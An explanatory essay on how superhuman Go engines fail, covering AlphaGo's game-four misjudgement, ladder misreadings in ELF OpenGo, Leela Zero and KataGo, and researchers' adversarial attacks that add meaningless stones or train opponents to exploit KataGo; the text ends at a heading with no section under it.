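During the game, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but got confused on move 87, according to 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*. He then clarified that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo only realised this at around move 87. Hassabis (2016) also places the mistake at move 79 in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Google's log of the match.

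In a further message, reprinted in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, Hassabis explained that by "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network. The network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85 in between, and Go Game Guru considered the last two appropriate.

Hassabis gave only one number in these messages. He did not say how far the estimate fell, or give the overall result of the search after it combined the value network with the played-out games. AlphaGo was set to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it played on for more than ninety moves after the initial drop at move 87. If the setting applied to the same estimate throughout, the estimate was still above 20% after that drop.

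AlphaGo's 70% estimate may have been right when it was choosing move 79, since L10 was still available and may have won. The clearer error is that the estimate stayed high after K10. K10 alone may not have lost the game. An called Black's move 105 the final losing move, which taken literally would mean that AlphaGo could still have won until then. That is hard to reconcile with Lee being ahead from move 92, but commentators often use "losing move" loosely for the point where the last practical chance disappears.

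An engine's estimate of its winning chances can also stay steady when it plays a move that looks bad but turns out to be harmless. In the fifth game, AlphaGo played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let one of its own groups die. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, discusses the exchange in *Game 5*, a commentary that DeepMind hosts in translation. He writes that he checked the data and that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game four, because its estimate had barely changed. The estimate rose above 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won.

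At the moment of the strange move, however, the two games looked the same, because the value network gave no sign of trouble at move 79 of game four either. Only the later moves showed that AlphaGo's evaluation was wrong in game four and right in the other game.

### The one-in-10,000 figure

Google DeepMind states on its AlphaGo page that move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. People often cite this figure as a measure of how brilliant the move was.

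The statement does not explain where the number comes from. A poster in the forum thread guessed, very likely correctly, that it was the policy network's probability. The network had learned its probabilities from human games, so the number would estimate how often a strong human player would choose L11 in that position, not how good the move is.

It is also a poor estimate of how likely Lee was to play it. The training games were played by amateurs, mostly in ordinary situations. Lee was one of the best players in the world, and he was losing and needed complications. Other humans did find the move surprising. Gu Li said he had not foreseen it, and according to one poster, neither had Redmond. Another poster objected that a wedge is a standard technique that AlphaGo should have seen.

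DeepMind gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for move 37 of game two, which AlphaGo played. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) presents that move as the one that showed AlphaGo's potential. So AlphaGo's search could examine and choose a move despite its low probability.

David Ormerod of Go Game Guru suspected that the search had neglected an important line because it looked irrelevant, a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The low probability AlphaGo assigned to move 78 gives this idea only limited support. It can explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for the wedge when choosing move 77, but not why it played K10 at move 79, when the wedge was already on the board. Either the search must have neglected a later move, or the value network must have misjudged the resulting positions.

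The surprise may still have hurt AlphaGo indirectly. AlphaGo could reuse its analysis from earlier turns, which gave it many already examined positions after an expected move, but it would have had very few after the wedge. It nevertheless spent only about its usual minute on move 79, according to a chart of thinking times posted in the forum thread, and took longer over move 87, when its evaluation changed. One poster doubted that extra time at move 79 would have helped, because the value network needed another eight moves on the board to detect the problem.

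### The poor moves from 87 to 101

After the estimate fell, AlphaGo made a series of mistakes that baffled the commentators. According to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, they wondered whether the moves were errors or another unusual strategy that would make sense later. Ormerod described moves 87 to 101 as typical of programs that use Monte Carlo methods.

At move 97, AlphaGo placed a stone at C4 in the lower left, directly between two white stones. If Lee had ignored it, AlphaGo could have played C5 next and connected to a stone at C6. Lee played C5 himself, which left the C4 stone with one liberty, and captured it at move 138.

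Such moves follow from what AlphaGo was trained to do. It maximises its probability of winning, whatever the margin, so it chooses a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. This makes its play safe and sometimes slack when it is ahead. If it is losing, a solid move that loses by two points is worth no more than a wild one that loses by thirty. Mile Gu, an observer quoted by 9to5Google, explains that a losing AlphaGo picks moves that work only if the opponent makes a mistake.

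A strong human in the same situation would also take risks, but would look for a threat that is difficult to answer. A threat with one obvious answer is no use against a professional. AlphaGo's search can overrate it, because the value of a move is an average over the replies the search has tried. Suppose nine tenths of the visits go to the correct reply, after which Black has a 10% chance, and one tenth go to replies that lose for White, after which Black has a 90% chance. The average is

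0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%.

If a quiet move that keeps the game close has a 15% chance of winning, the search still chooses the threat, which has only a 10% chance against a competent opponent. More visits would normally move the average towards the threat's value after the correct reply. The played-out games can make the problem worse because the simple policy that plays them makes many mistakes for both sides.

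Each failed threat also hurts the player who makes it, for example by losing a stone, as at C4, or by removing a weakness in the opponent's position that would have been useful later. According to the forum thread's opening post, AlphaGo threw away all such remaining chances in the centre. This general explanation of moves 87 to 101 is consistent with how the program worked, but outsiders could not check it against individual moves, such as move 97, because DeepMind did not publish the search behind each move at the time.

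### What DeepMind said about the cause

On the day of the game, Hassabis said the DeepMind team was not yet sure what had happened, according to The Verge Today. beSUCCESS reports that at the press conference he said Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes, and that David Silver, the lead researcher, pointed out that AlphaGo learns through self-play. Hassabis also expected the loss to help the team identify weaknesses, according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016).

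Lee said that AlphaGo had more difficulty with Black and reacted badly to unexpected moves, according to DW. There was little evidence for the first weakness, since AlphaGo had won game two with Black. Lee asked to play Black himself in game five, tried a similar strategy of taking territory first, and lost. One win and one loss are too few to show whether surprise moves were a real weakness, but unlike the people who later beat KataGo, Lee had not found a method that worked repeatedly.

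DeepMind's researchers came to call errors like the one in game four "delusions". In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Silver described them as holes in the program's knowledge, kinds of position that it systematically misunderstands. Unlike an ordinary oversight, a delusion can last for many moves, as the value network's misjudgment did from move 79 to move 87.

His remedy was to let the program correct its own errors. A program with a delusion will eventually lose a self-play game because of it, and training on the result then improves its evaluation. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, relied entirely on this method. It learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did, and used no human games or rollouts.

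AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. It was clearly a much stronger player, but the result does not show that its delusions were gone. DeepMind had changed several things at once, and the losing program was not designed to find delusions in particular. Self-play also corrects a misjudgement only if one side exploits it.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after a match against Ke Jie in May 2017 and never released the program, so outside researchers could not test it on the wedge again or search for other positions that it misjudged. They have had to look for such errors in the open-source programs that copied its methods. One of the first errors to attract attention was the misreading of ladders, which are among the first things a human beginner learns to read.

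## Ladders in Go: long forced sequences that networks misread

In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. Superhuman Go engines have misjudged ladders, and one still got some wrong after playing 20 million training games against itself.

### A ladder from corner to corner

Suppose Black has a stone at D4, near the lower left corner, and White has stones at C4, D3, D5 and E3. Black's stone has one liberty left, so White threatens to capture it on the next move, which Go players call *atari*. Black escapes to E4, and the two connected stones have two liberties, E5 and F4. White plays F4, so Black has to extend to E5, which again leaves two liberties, E6 and F5. White takes E6, Black must play F5, White takes G5, and Black must play F6.

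After every two moves by each player, the same shape reappears one point up and one point to the right. If the rest of the board is empty, the chase ends in the upper right corner, where Black runs out of room at T18. White plays T19 and captures 30 stones.

If there is also a black stone at Q16, twelve rows and twelve columns from D4, Black's chain reaches Q15 on the 45th move of the chase, connects to this stone and has three liberties. White can no longer capture the chain, and White's own stones along the path are weak. For example, Black could play at E7, which would put the white stones at E6 and F7 in atari at the same time, and White could save only one.

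White should not start the chase if the stone at Q16, called a ladder breaker, is on the board. If it is absent, Black should not try to escape, because every extension adds to the loss. The lower left corner looks the same in both cases.

Beginners who know that a ladder's shape repeats can follow the diagonal with a finger until it meets a stone or the edge, without calculating 45 separate moves. In a blog post on its Go engine, Facebook AI Research (2019) writes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

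### Why a network finds this hard

A network like AlphaZero's processes the board once, through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step until the ladder ends. These engines use convolutional networks, in which a typical layer computes a new value for each point from the point itself and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer.

A network with 20 blocks of two layers each has about 40 layers, enough to carry information across a 19-by-19 board. But it has to learn from examples how to follow a diagonal of any length, in any direction, and how each nearby stone affects the result. Facebook's researchers think it probably learns this by brute force, with extra training for each extra length of ladder, rather than picking up the general pattern.

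The blog post argues that Monte Carlo tree search struggles with ladders, even though they have hardly any branches and search ought to help. The reason it gives is that the probability of choosing every correct move in a long sequence is low, even if each one is likely. At 95% per move, the probability of 45 correct moves in a row is about 10%. This calculation is a simplification, since the search does not draw its moves at random.

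Averaging causes a further delay. Suppose the value network gives Black an 80% chance of winning in each of the first 40 positions of a doomed escape, and 0% in the next 20. After 60 visits straight down the ladder, the average is still

(40 × 80% + 20 × 0%) / 60 ≈ 53%.

The search may choose the escape even after reaching positions that the network correctly evaluates as lost for Black. With fewer visits it might not reach them, much as in the horizon effect in chess.

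### The ELF OpenGo experiment

The Facebook engine is ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. DeepMind had reported that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders very late in training, and Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined this more closely in *ELF OpenGo*.

They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, where they had entered the early version. From each game they took the decisive position for the ladder, then added its rotations and reflections, for a total of 800 positions. They gave these to networks from different stages of a new training run and recorded how often each played a wrong move with 1,600 and 6,400 visits.

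The mistake rate fluctuated a lot. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed constant, rose after each reduction in the learning rate, and then recovered. Searches with 6,400 visits generally did better than those with 1,600, but still made mistakes. The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the numbers. It concludes that the network never fully mastered ladders.

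Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning a built-in tendency to learn this kind of rule, and that they memorise specific situations instead. The fluctuations fit this explanation, since a network that had learned the general rule would probably not keep losing it. But the researchers did not test this directly, for example by training on short ladders and testing on longer ones.

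The researchers chose positions in which a ladder was decisive, and they describe the test set as difficult, so the mistake rate should not be read as an error rate for ordinary games. The 800 positions also include only 100 distinct ones, each in eight orientations.

In some of its games against professionals, however, ELF OpenGo, which was using about 80,000 visits per move, suddenly lowered its estimate of its winning chances. The paper takes these drops as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage in these games but could not hold it.

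In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a talk about the project, Tian, Zitnick and colleagues say that they did not solve ladders. They explain that information about the result spreads very slowly through training because only one long path is correct. An engine that runs from a ladder and loses the game first learns to stop running sooner, and eventually not to run at all. The finished engine is strong because it avoids ladders by choosing other moves. This works well in self-play, but it means that a high rating is weak evidence that the engine reads ladders well.

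### Leela Zero's ladders

Leela Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and like the original it has no ladder information in its input. Most reports of its ladder problems are forum posts, which are less reliable than a controlled test. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), players discuss a game against a human in which Leela Zero had trouble with ladders. One player had expected the network to learn through self-play that it could not judge long ladders, and to avoid them, as ELF OpenGo later did.

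Another poster, Bill Spight, suggested that ladder errors persist because both sides in self-play have the same blind spot. If neither can tell whether a ladder works, neither plays it out, and training never provides the result that would correct the error. AlphaGo's delusions could survive self-play for the same reason.

A larger network may help. *How LZ reads out ladders* describes 28 tests by a forum user. The 20-block network misjudged the ladder, while the 40-block network seemed to recognise its status without any search. The user cautions that this was a single position, and that a ladder can begin several moves into a variation, where the search may spend too few visits on it to reach the end.

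*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives better evidence that the large network learned something general. It studies how Leela Zero's 40-block network detects ladder breakers when it plays without search. Each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each point on the board. The researchers found that one channel was overwhelmingly important for the network's judgement of ladders. It appeared almost as early in the network as it could, given how fast information spreads between points.

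A dedicated channel is hard to reconcile with pure memorisation of whole positions, which would not need one. The result does not show that the network always evaluates ladders correctly, and the researchers call it only a first step towards understanding the mechanism.

### KataGo receives the answer

KataGo avoids most of the difficulty because a separate, conventional program reads the ladders and passes the results to the network. Wu lists 18 grids of zeros and ones in the network's input, each with one entry per point on the board. Three mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder now, or could have captured one or two turns ago. A fourth marks moves that would catch enemy stones in a ladder.

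In the example above, the ladder program would follow the chase to the end, so the network would not have to work out whether Q16 matters. The program would mark the black stone at D4 as capturable if Q16 were empty, but not if a black stone stood there. This is easy to program because each player has so few sensible moves.

The idea was not new, since the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol also used computed ladder information. DeepMind dropped it for AlphaGo Zero.

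Wu trained a version of KataGo without its Go-specific inputs, including those for ladders, to measure how much they help. This version also lacked two small adjustments concerning passes and the end of the game. After about two days of training, it was 161 rating points weaker than the normal version and would have needed about 1.55 times as much training to match it. The experiment does not show how much the ladder inputs contribute on their own, because it removed them together with several others. It also measured playing strength, not mistakes in ladders.

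KataGo reads ordinary ladders correctly but can still misread a more complicated one. Wang and colleagues consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo, in a list of known failures that draws largely on discussions with Wu. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, the forum user sunshower posted a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. Even after more than 500,000 visits, KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time recommended a losing move that relied on a ladder that does not work. An older KataGo network had no problem with the same position, so further training had apparently made this judgement worse.

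Wu replied in the thread that KataGo seemed to have misread a deep ladder-breaking tactic. He called it "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading" and said he would see whether it could serve as a training example. The ladder input probably could not prevent the error. Wu's paper defines a ladder as a series of ataris that the defender cannot escape. But the defender may be able to break the ladder with a stone that makes a threat elsewhere, which the attacker has to answer, and a program that follows only the chase will miss this.

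The repair therefore gives the network the answer to one narrow question, and the network still has to learn everything else. Wang and colleagues add that this approach cannot fix weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet or that are too hard to describe in code. For example, nobody had thought to write a special input for cyclic groups before an attacker exploited them.

### Other things that Go engines misread

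In a simpler error, Go engines occasionally overlook that a player can capture a group on the next move, even though an intermediate human player would notice. The known cases involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations. Long ladders are difficult for a different reason, since the fleeing group never has more than two liberties to count.

In a comment on the study of Leela Zero's network, a Go expert, apparently Wu himself, describes positions where Leela Zero failed to recognize that a large group was in atari. He concludes that such networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb rather than a correct general method of counting liberties. These rules almost always work, and training does not correct the rare cases where they fail. KataGo's input again helps, by marking stones with one, two or three liberties. Wang and colleagues say that this mitigates the problem, a more cautious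 claim than the one they make about ladders.

Some openings also require long and precise reading. In the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening named after the professional Mi Yuting, a player has to find several unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage. Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training. As of 2023, other engines still played some of these variations badly.

Wang and colleagues constructed another position in which every step is easy but the player must not make a single mistake. Black has several separate groups and can win by connecting all of them, which surrounds a large white group. Whenever White plays between two black groups, Black must connect those two immediately. Otherwise, Black can connect any two groups. A human can follow this rule without calculating, but when KataGo played the position against itself, Black lost 40% of the games.

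A small error rate per move could explain such a high failure rate. If Black had to make 20 correct replies and had a 2.5% chance of getting each one wrong, Black would fail in about 40% of games. This position, unlike those from the ladder tests, would hardly ever arise in a real game, and Wang and colleagues do not mention a fix for it.

Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, can also occasionally beat an engine. Training usually does not cover it. It is unreliable because games are long enough that the engine will often play a good move that happens to break the symmetry.

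Some positions also can't be judged with certainty by anyone. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that researchers have used engines similar to AlphaZero to analyse a notoriously difficult problem from the classical Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, without a definitive result. The paper studies programs that can prove whether a group lives or dies in a limited area. These programs could provide exact answers for checking an engine on such local problems, as tablebases do for chess endgames.

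Fixing failures one at a time requires someone to find each one first, so Wang and colleagues call for algorithms that search for weaknesses automatically.

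## Go positions changed by one or two meaningless stones

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that automatically finds errors in Go engines. It takes a position that an engine handles correctly, adds one or two stones that should make no difference, and checks whether the engine now makes a mistake. Lan and colleagues point out that ladders confuse engines in ordinary games, whereas their algorithm looks for failures in positions almost identical to ones the engine plays well.

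Their main example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. It is Black's turn, and KataGo with 50 visits correctly plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. The researchers then add a black stone and a white stone at B19 and P1, two points on the edge in areas that already belong to one player. E1 is still the best move, but KataGo now plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up a much larger area and probably loses the game. An amateur can see that E1 is worth more. With the extra stones on the board, the policy network gives E1 such a low probability that a 50-visit search fails to identify it as the best move.

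### When a stone is meaningless

The rules of chess guarantee that a pawnless position keeps its true value when the board is rotated. No rule guarantees that an extra Go stone changes nothing, so Lan and colleagues rely on a strong engine as an "examiner", in their case KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the player to move wins from position s. A stone a is meaningless if

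|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1,

where F(s, a) is the position after one player places the stone and the other passes. The stone is then worth no more than a pass, to within ten percentage points.

The one-stone attack adds a stone and a pass, and the two-stone attack adds one black and one white stone. Both attacks leave the same player to move. The examiner's estimates for the original board s and the altered board s′ may differ by at most 0.1. In the two-stone attack, each stone must also be meaningless on its own. Otherwise a valuable black stone and an equally valuable white one could cancel out, and an amateur would have trouble confirming that they did. The researchers allow stones only in territory that the examiner's network firmly assigns to one player.

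The examiner can misjudge the altered board too, because it relies on the same kind of network as the engines under attack. Lan and colleagues therefore give it a hint. They make it evaluate the altered board after a*, the best move from the original board, and use the higher of two estimates:

max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*)).

The subtraction is needed because the opponent moves next. With this hint, KataGo can serve as the examiner in an attack on its own network.

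### Value attacks and policy attacks

A value attack targets the network's estimate of the result, v. It succeeds if the network roughly agrees with the examiner on the original board but not on the altered one:

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η,

where the researchers set η to 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose the examiner gives Black a 90% chance on both boards, and the network gives 85% on the first and 30% on the second. The second estimate is off by 60 points, which is enough for the lower threshold but not for the higher one.

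A policy attack targets the engine's choice of move. On the original board, the value after the engine's move must be within 0.15 of the examiner's estimate for the position. On the altered board, the engine's new move must lower the examiner's estimate by at least η. Lan and colleagues also require the old move to still be good on the altered board and the new move to be bad on the original board. A human checking the result can then compare two moves instead of judging the whole position.

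This is weaker evidence than a failed symmetry check in chess. With a half-point komi, every position is a win for one side, so two boards that the examiner puts at 55% and 45% count as equivalent but may have different true values. The high failure thresholds reduce this problem. A successful value attack at η = 0.5 means the network's own two estimates differ by at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25, which is more than the examiner's tolerance can explain.

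An error that the examiner shares is harder to rule out, because if the examiner misjudges both boards in the same way, the algorithm treats its evaluation as correct. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player writes that current neural Go programs all badly misjudge the same final positions.

### Searching backwards through a game

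A game has about 300 positions with some 150 legal moves each. Testing each move with 800 visits would take 300 × 150 × 800 = 36 million network evaluations, not counting pairs of stones. Even with only meaningless stones added, an average game had about 600,000 altered boards to check.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually also have gained something one move earlier, when the board was emptier. So once the examiner finds that a stone matters, the algorithm fully tests it at earlier positions only if a quick evaluation suggests that it has become meaningless.

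The larger saving comes from running the cheap program first. The target network needs one evaluation for an altered board, and the examiner needs 800. The examiner's estimate can change by at most 0.1 between the two boards, so a value attack can succeed only if

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η − 0.1.

The algorithm already has V(s), the examiner's estimate for the original board. At η = 0.5, it can discard every altered board on which the network's estimate is within 0.4 of V(s). This removes more than 99% of the altered boards without running the examiner.

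For policy attacks on KataGo's network at η = 0.5, the algorithm used an average of 128,228 network evaluations and 666 examiner runs per game, or about 661,000 evaluations in total. Running the examiner on all 128,228 boards would have taken about 103 million evaluations, 155 times as many. The ratio was at least 80 for every network and threshold except in value attacks on CGI, a program from Taiwan, where the algorithm found errors almost immediately.

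### Results for four networks

Lan and colleagues attacked the KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI networks, running without search, on 99 games. The games came from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, matches involving its predecessor AlphaGo Master, and the finals of two professional tournaments. The table gives the share of games in which the algorithm found a failure at η = 0.7 with one or two stones, and the average number of boards it gave the network per game.

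| Network | Value attack succeeded | Boards tried | Policy attack succeeded | Boards tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 94% | 44,638 | 82% | 231,895 |
| Leela Zero | 84% | 96,134 | 93% | 36,438 |
| ELF OpenGo | 87% | 42,503 | 88% | 31,258 |
| CGI | 100% | 45 | 89% | 24,915 |

The algorithm succeeds on a game if it finds one failure anywhere in it, so these are not error rates per position. Except for CGI's value estimates, it had to try tens of thousands of boards per game. But some of the failures are extreme. For KataGo, the algorithm still found value errors in 62% of games and policy errors in 48% at η = 0.9.

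KataGo is by far the strongest of the four engines, followed by Leela Zero, with ELF OpenGo and CGI about level. Lan and colleagues report the same order for the robustness of the engines' policies, but they rank Leela Zero's value estimate as the most robust, followed by those of ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI.

That agreement mostly comes from KataGo, whose policy took about six times as many boards to mislead as any other policy. The other three had similar results, though Leela Zero's policy did worst by share of games. KataGo may also have benefited because the examiner was a KataGo network, and the algorithm misses an error that both make. But KataGo would have had the same advantage in the value attack, where it did poorly.

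The attack worked on games by professionals, amateurs and engines. It worked least often on games that Master played against human champions, where the policy attack succeeded 80% of the time. A possible explanation is that Master never lost to them, and a player who is far ahead can make a poor move and still win. To test this, the researchers had KataGo play a weaker version of itself. When the weaker version had only five visits per move, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. It succeeded more often as the opponents became more evenly matched.

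Search made the attack harder, but with 50 visits KataGo still chose a losing move in 68% of the 19 self-play games.

The method also works outside Go. In NoGo, players place stones on a Go board but may not capture, and a player with no legal move loses. The game has no human experts, so Lan and colleagues used a traditional Monte Carlo program to confirm the errors. The neural engine they tested had won all 1,000 of its games against this program. In 10 of 20 self-play games on a 9-by-9 board, the algorithm found a mistake by the engine's network that the much weaker program could detect.

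### What amateurs could confirm

Three amateur Go players, ranked from 2 kyu (intermediate) to 5 dan (strong), checked 100 randomly chosen examples. For 90 of them, they quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They accepted the other 10 after longer thought and discussion. In one of these, the added stone at J3 can capture a black stone at J2, which looks useful but does not change who is winning.

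The amateurs also compared the engine's moves before and after the change. They recognised every wrong move by a network without search, but only 70% of those made with search. Lan and colleagues explain that search avoids the most obvious blunders, so the remaining ones are subtler. In the study, the 90% figure refers to the added stones, although the abstract applies it to the engine's bad moves.

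The check supports the examiner's verdicts, but it was not blind. The amateurs saw both boards and both moves, and the researchers do not mention including any pairs in which the engine's new move was fine.

### Too much weight on the last move

Policy attacks often succeed because the networks rely too heavily on the last move played. In the main example, White's last real move was E3, two points from E1. If KataGo's network receives E3 as the last move, it chooses E1 even without search. The two added stones make E3 the third-last move instead.

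Networks need some information about earlier moves. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, explain that AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last eight positions because the stones on the board do not fully determine the state of the game. For example, Go restricts moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives the locations of the last five moves. The networks learn to depend on the opponent's last move, probably because the best reply is often close to it.

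An early version of Leela Chess Zero was similarly inconsistent. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes giving it the same position with and without the preceding moves. Without those moves, it overlooked a pin that let its opponent win its queen, but when they were included it saw the pin and castled.

Lan and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They construct a second input s̄ with the same stones but a different move in last place, and average the two policies:

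p_r(a|s) = ½(p(a|s) + p(a|s̄)).

Suppose the network gives the wrong move 90% and the right one 1%, but gives them 3% and 95% when the order of the earlier moves is changed. The averages are 46.5% and 48%, so the right move narrowly wins. On the self-play games at η = 0.5, averaging in this way reduced the success rate of policy attacks on KataGo's network from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. So either the order of the moves is only part of the cause, or one reordering does not fully correct for it. Averaging also doubles the number of network evaluations, and the paper does not report how it affects playing strength.

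### Are the positions realistic?

Wang and colleagues object that the altered input is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who can force a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

There are indeed easier ways to win games, but Lan and colleagues use their method to test whether an engine can find a decent move in any legal position, as they expect a human to. For that test, it does not matter how the stones got there.

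The unrealistic history is a more serious problem. It also affects the one-stone attack, because the player to move has either wasted a stone or passed, and KataGo's input includes recent passes. A network trained on sensible games may treat its own last move as evidence about the position, which would mislead it here.

KataGo's training was supposed to prepare it for such situations, but it included few moves as pointless as these. Wu deliberately added positions that arise from mistakes and would not occur in normal self-play. The training program tries an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, and in 5% of those cases it picks the move completely at random. Random moves therefore occur in about one position in 800, and two pointless moves in a row must be much rarer.

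People also use KataGo to analyse games it did not play, including games by weak players. Its sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has settings that limit the influence of "bad or bogus" earlier moves. By default, these settings are on for analysis and off for play. They might prevent some of the failures, but in the main example they could also hide the useful fact that White had just played E3. Lan and colleagues do not report a test with these settings.

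Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer an engine into the positions they found. Wang and colleagues' adversary, first presented in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), does win complete games by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Lan and colleagues replied that it would lose under human scoring. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary that does not need KataGo to pass too soon.

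## How a trained attacker beats KataGo with cyclic groups

The new adversary starts from an empty board and makes only legal moves. Wang and colleagues report that it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in more than 95% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones (a cyclic group), then surrounds and captures it. In ordinary play, the adversary is about as strong as a beginner.

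### What the attacker may use

The engine under attack is called the victim. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can give the victim's network any position and read its output, but cannot see the network's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. They also assume that the victim stays fixed, so it doesn't learn from its defeats.

Beating KataGo is not enough to make an attack successful, because a copy of KataGo that was trained for longer or allowed to search deeper could beat the original by playing better Go. The researchers therefore also tracked how much compute the adversary needed, and looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo would beat.

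### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary learns in much the same way as KataGo, but from games against KataGo instead of against itself. It trains only on its own turns, because it is meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

The adversary's search also had to change, because an ordinary tree search uses one network for both players and would look for KataGo's replies using the adversary's network. The modified search draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that has one refutation. If KataGo's policy network gives the refutation 5% and losing replies 95%, the modified search estimates the adversary's chance of winning at about 95%. An ordinary search that found the refutation would put it close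 to zero.

This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's search at each simulated KataGo turn, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that would be about 2.5 million visits per move, so the researchers mostly used the model without search.

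The adversary's network started with random parameters and would have lost every game against a strong KataGo. It could still learn something from losing, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. But the researchers mainly relied on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from all stages of its training, and the adversary moved on to a later network once it won more than half its games.

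The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The first 11 used successive KataGo networks without search, starting with a very early one. The rest used the strongest network, with visits increasing from 2 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance from each of these stages.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the estimated computing used to train KataGo.

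The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones keep the empty points in KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary wins with its corner.

In the sample of 250 games described earlier, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

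A little search defeats this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games with the low-compute model of its opponent and 88% with the exact model. At 16 visits, it won 8% with the exact model, and at 32 or more visits the attack no longer worked.

### Is it only a scoring trick?

Many Go players were unimpressed. In a LessWrong discussion in which Wang answered questions, commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won these games under any rules people use. KataGo's human users would be annoyed if it captured every dead stone before passing. One commenter argued that KataGo deserved praise for doing what people want instead of exploiting a technicality.

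Wang replied that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the experiment. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had turned off the option that makes it pass more readily against humans. KataGo's version of Tromp-Taylor does remove some dead stones, but only those that could not survive even if their owner could play any number of moves in a row. The adversary's scattered stones don't meet this condition. According to KataGo's author, games under these or nearly identical rules made up between a few per cent and 20% of the training data.

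His critics answered that such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn them. Search fixes the problem, and hardly anyone uses KataGo with so few visits. One commenter, citing a discussion among Go programmers, reported that for these reasons KataGo's author was not worried.

Wang is right that the network made an error, since it had been given the rules and its prediction was still wrong by more than 200 points. As the critics point out, though, this error has little bearing on KataGo as people use it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* makes the more modest claim that KataGo's safety from this attack under human rules is largely luck, because KataGo has no built-in model of human play.

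### The defence and its side effect

Wang and colleagues defended KataGo by banning it from passing early, and with this defense it won every test game against this adversary. The defended version may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row.

The defence makes KataGo slightly weaker. In games against the normal version, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 rating points.

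The defence also created a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff between two groups, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. But the defended KataGo isn't allowed to pass while it can still move in the seki. In one example, normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, but it lost to normal KataGo.

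### A cyclic-attack game, phase by phase

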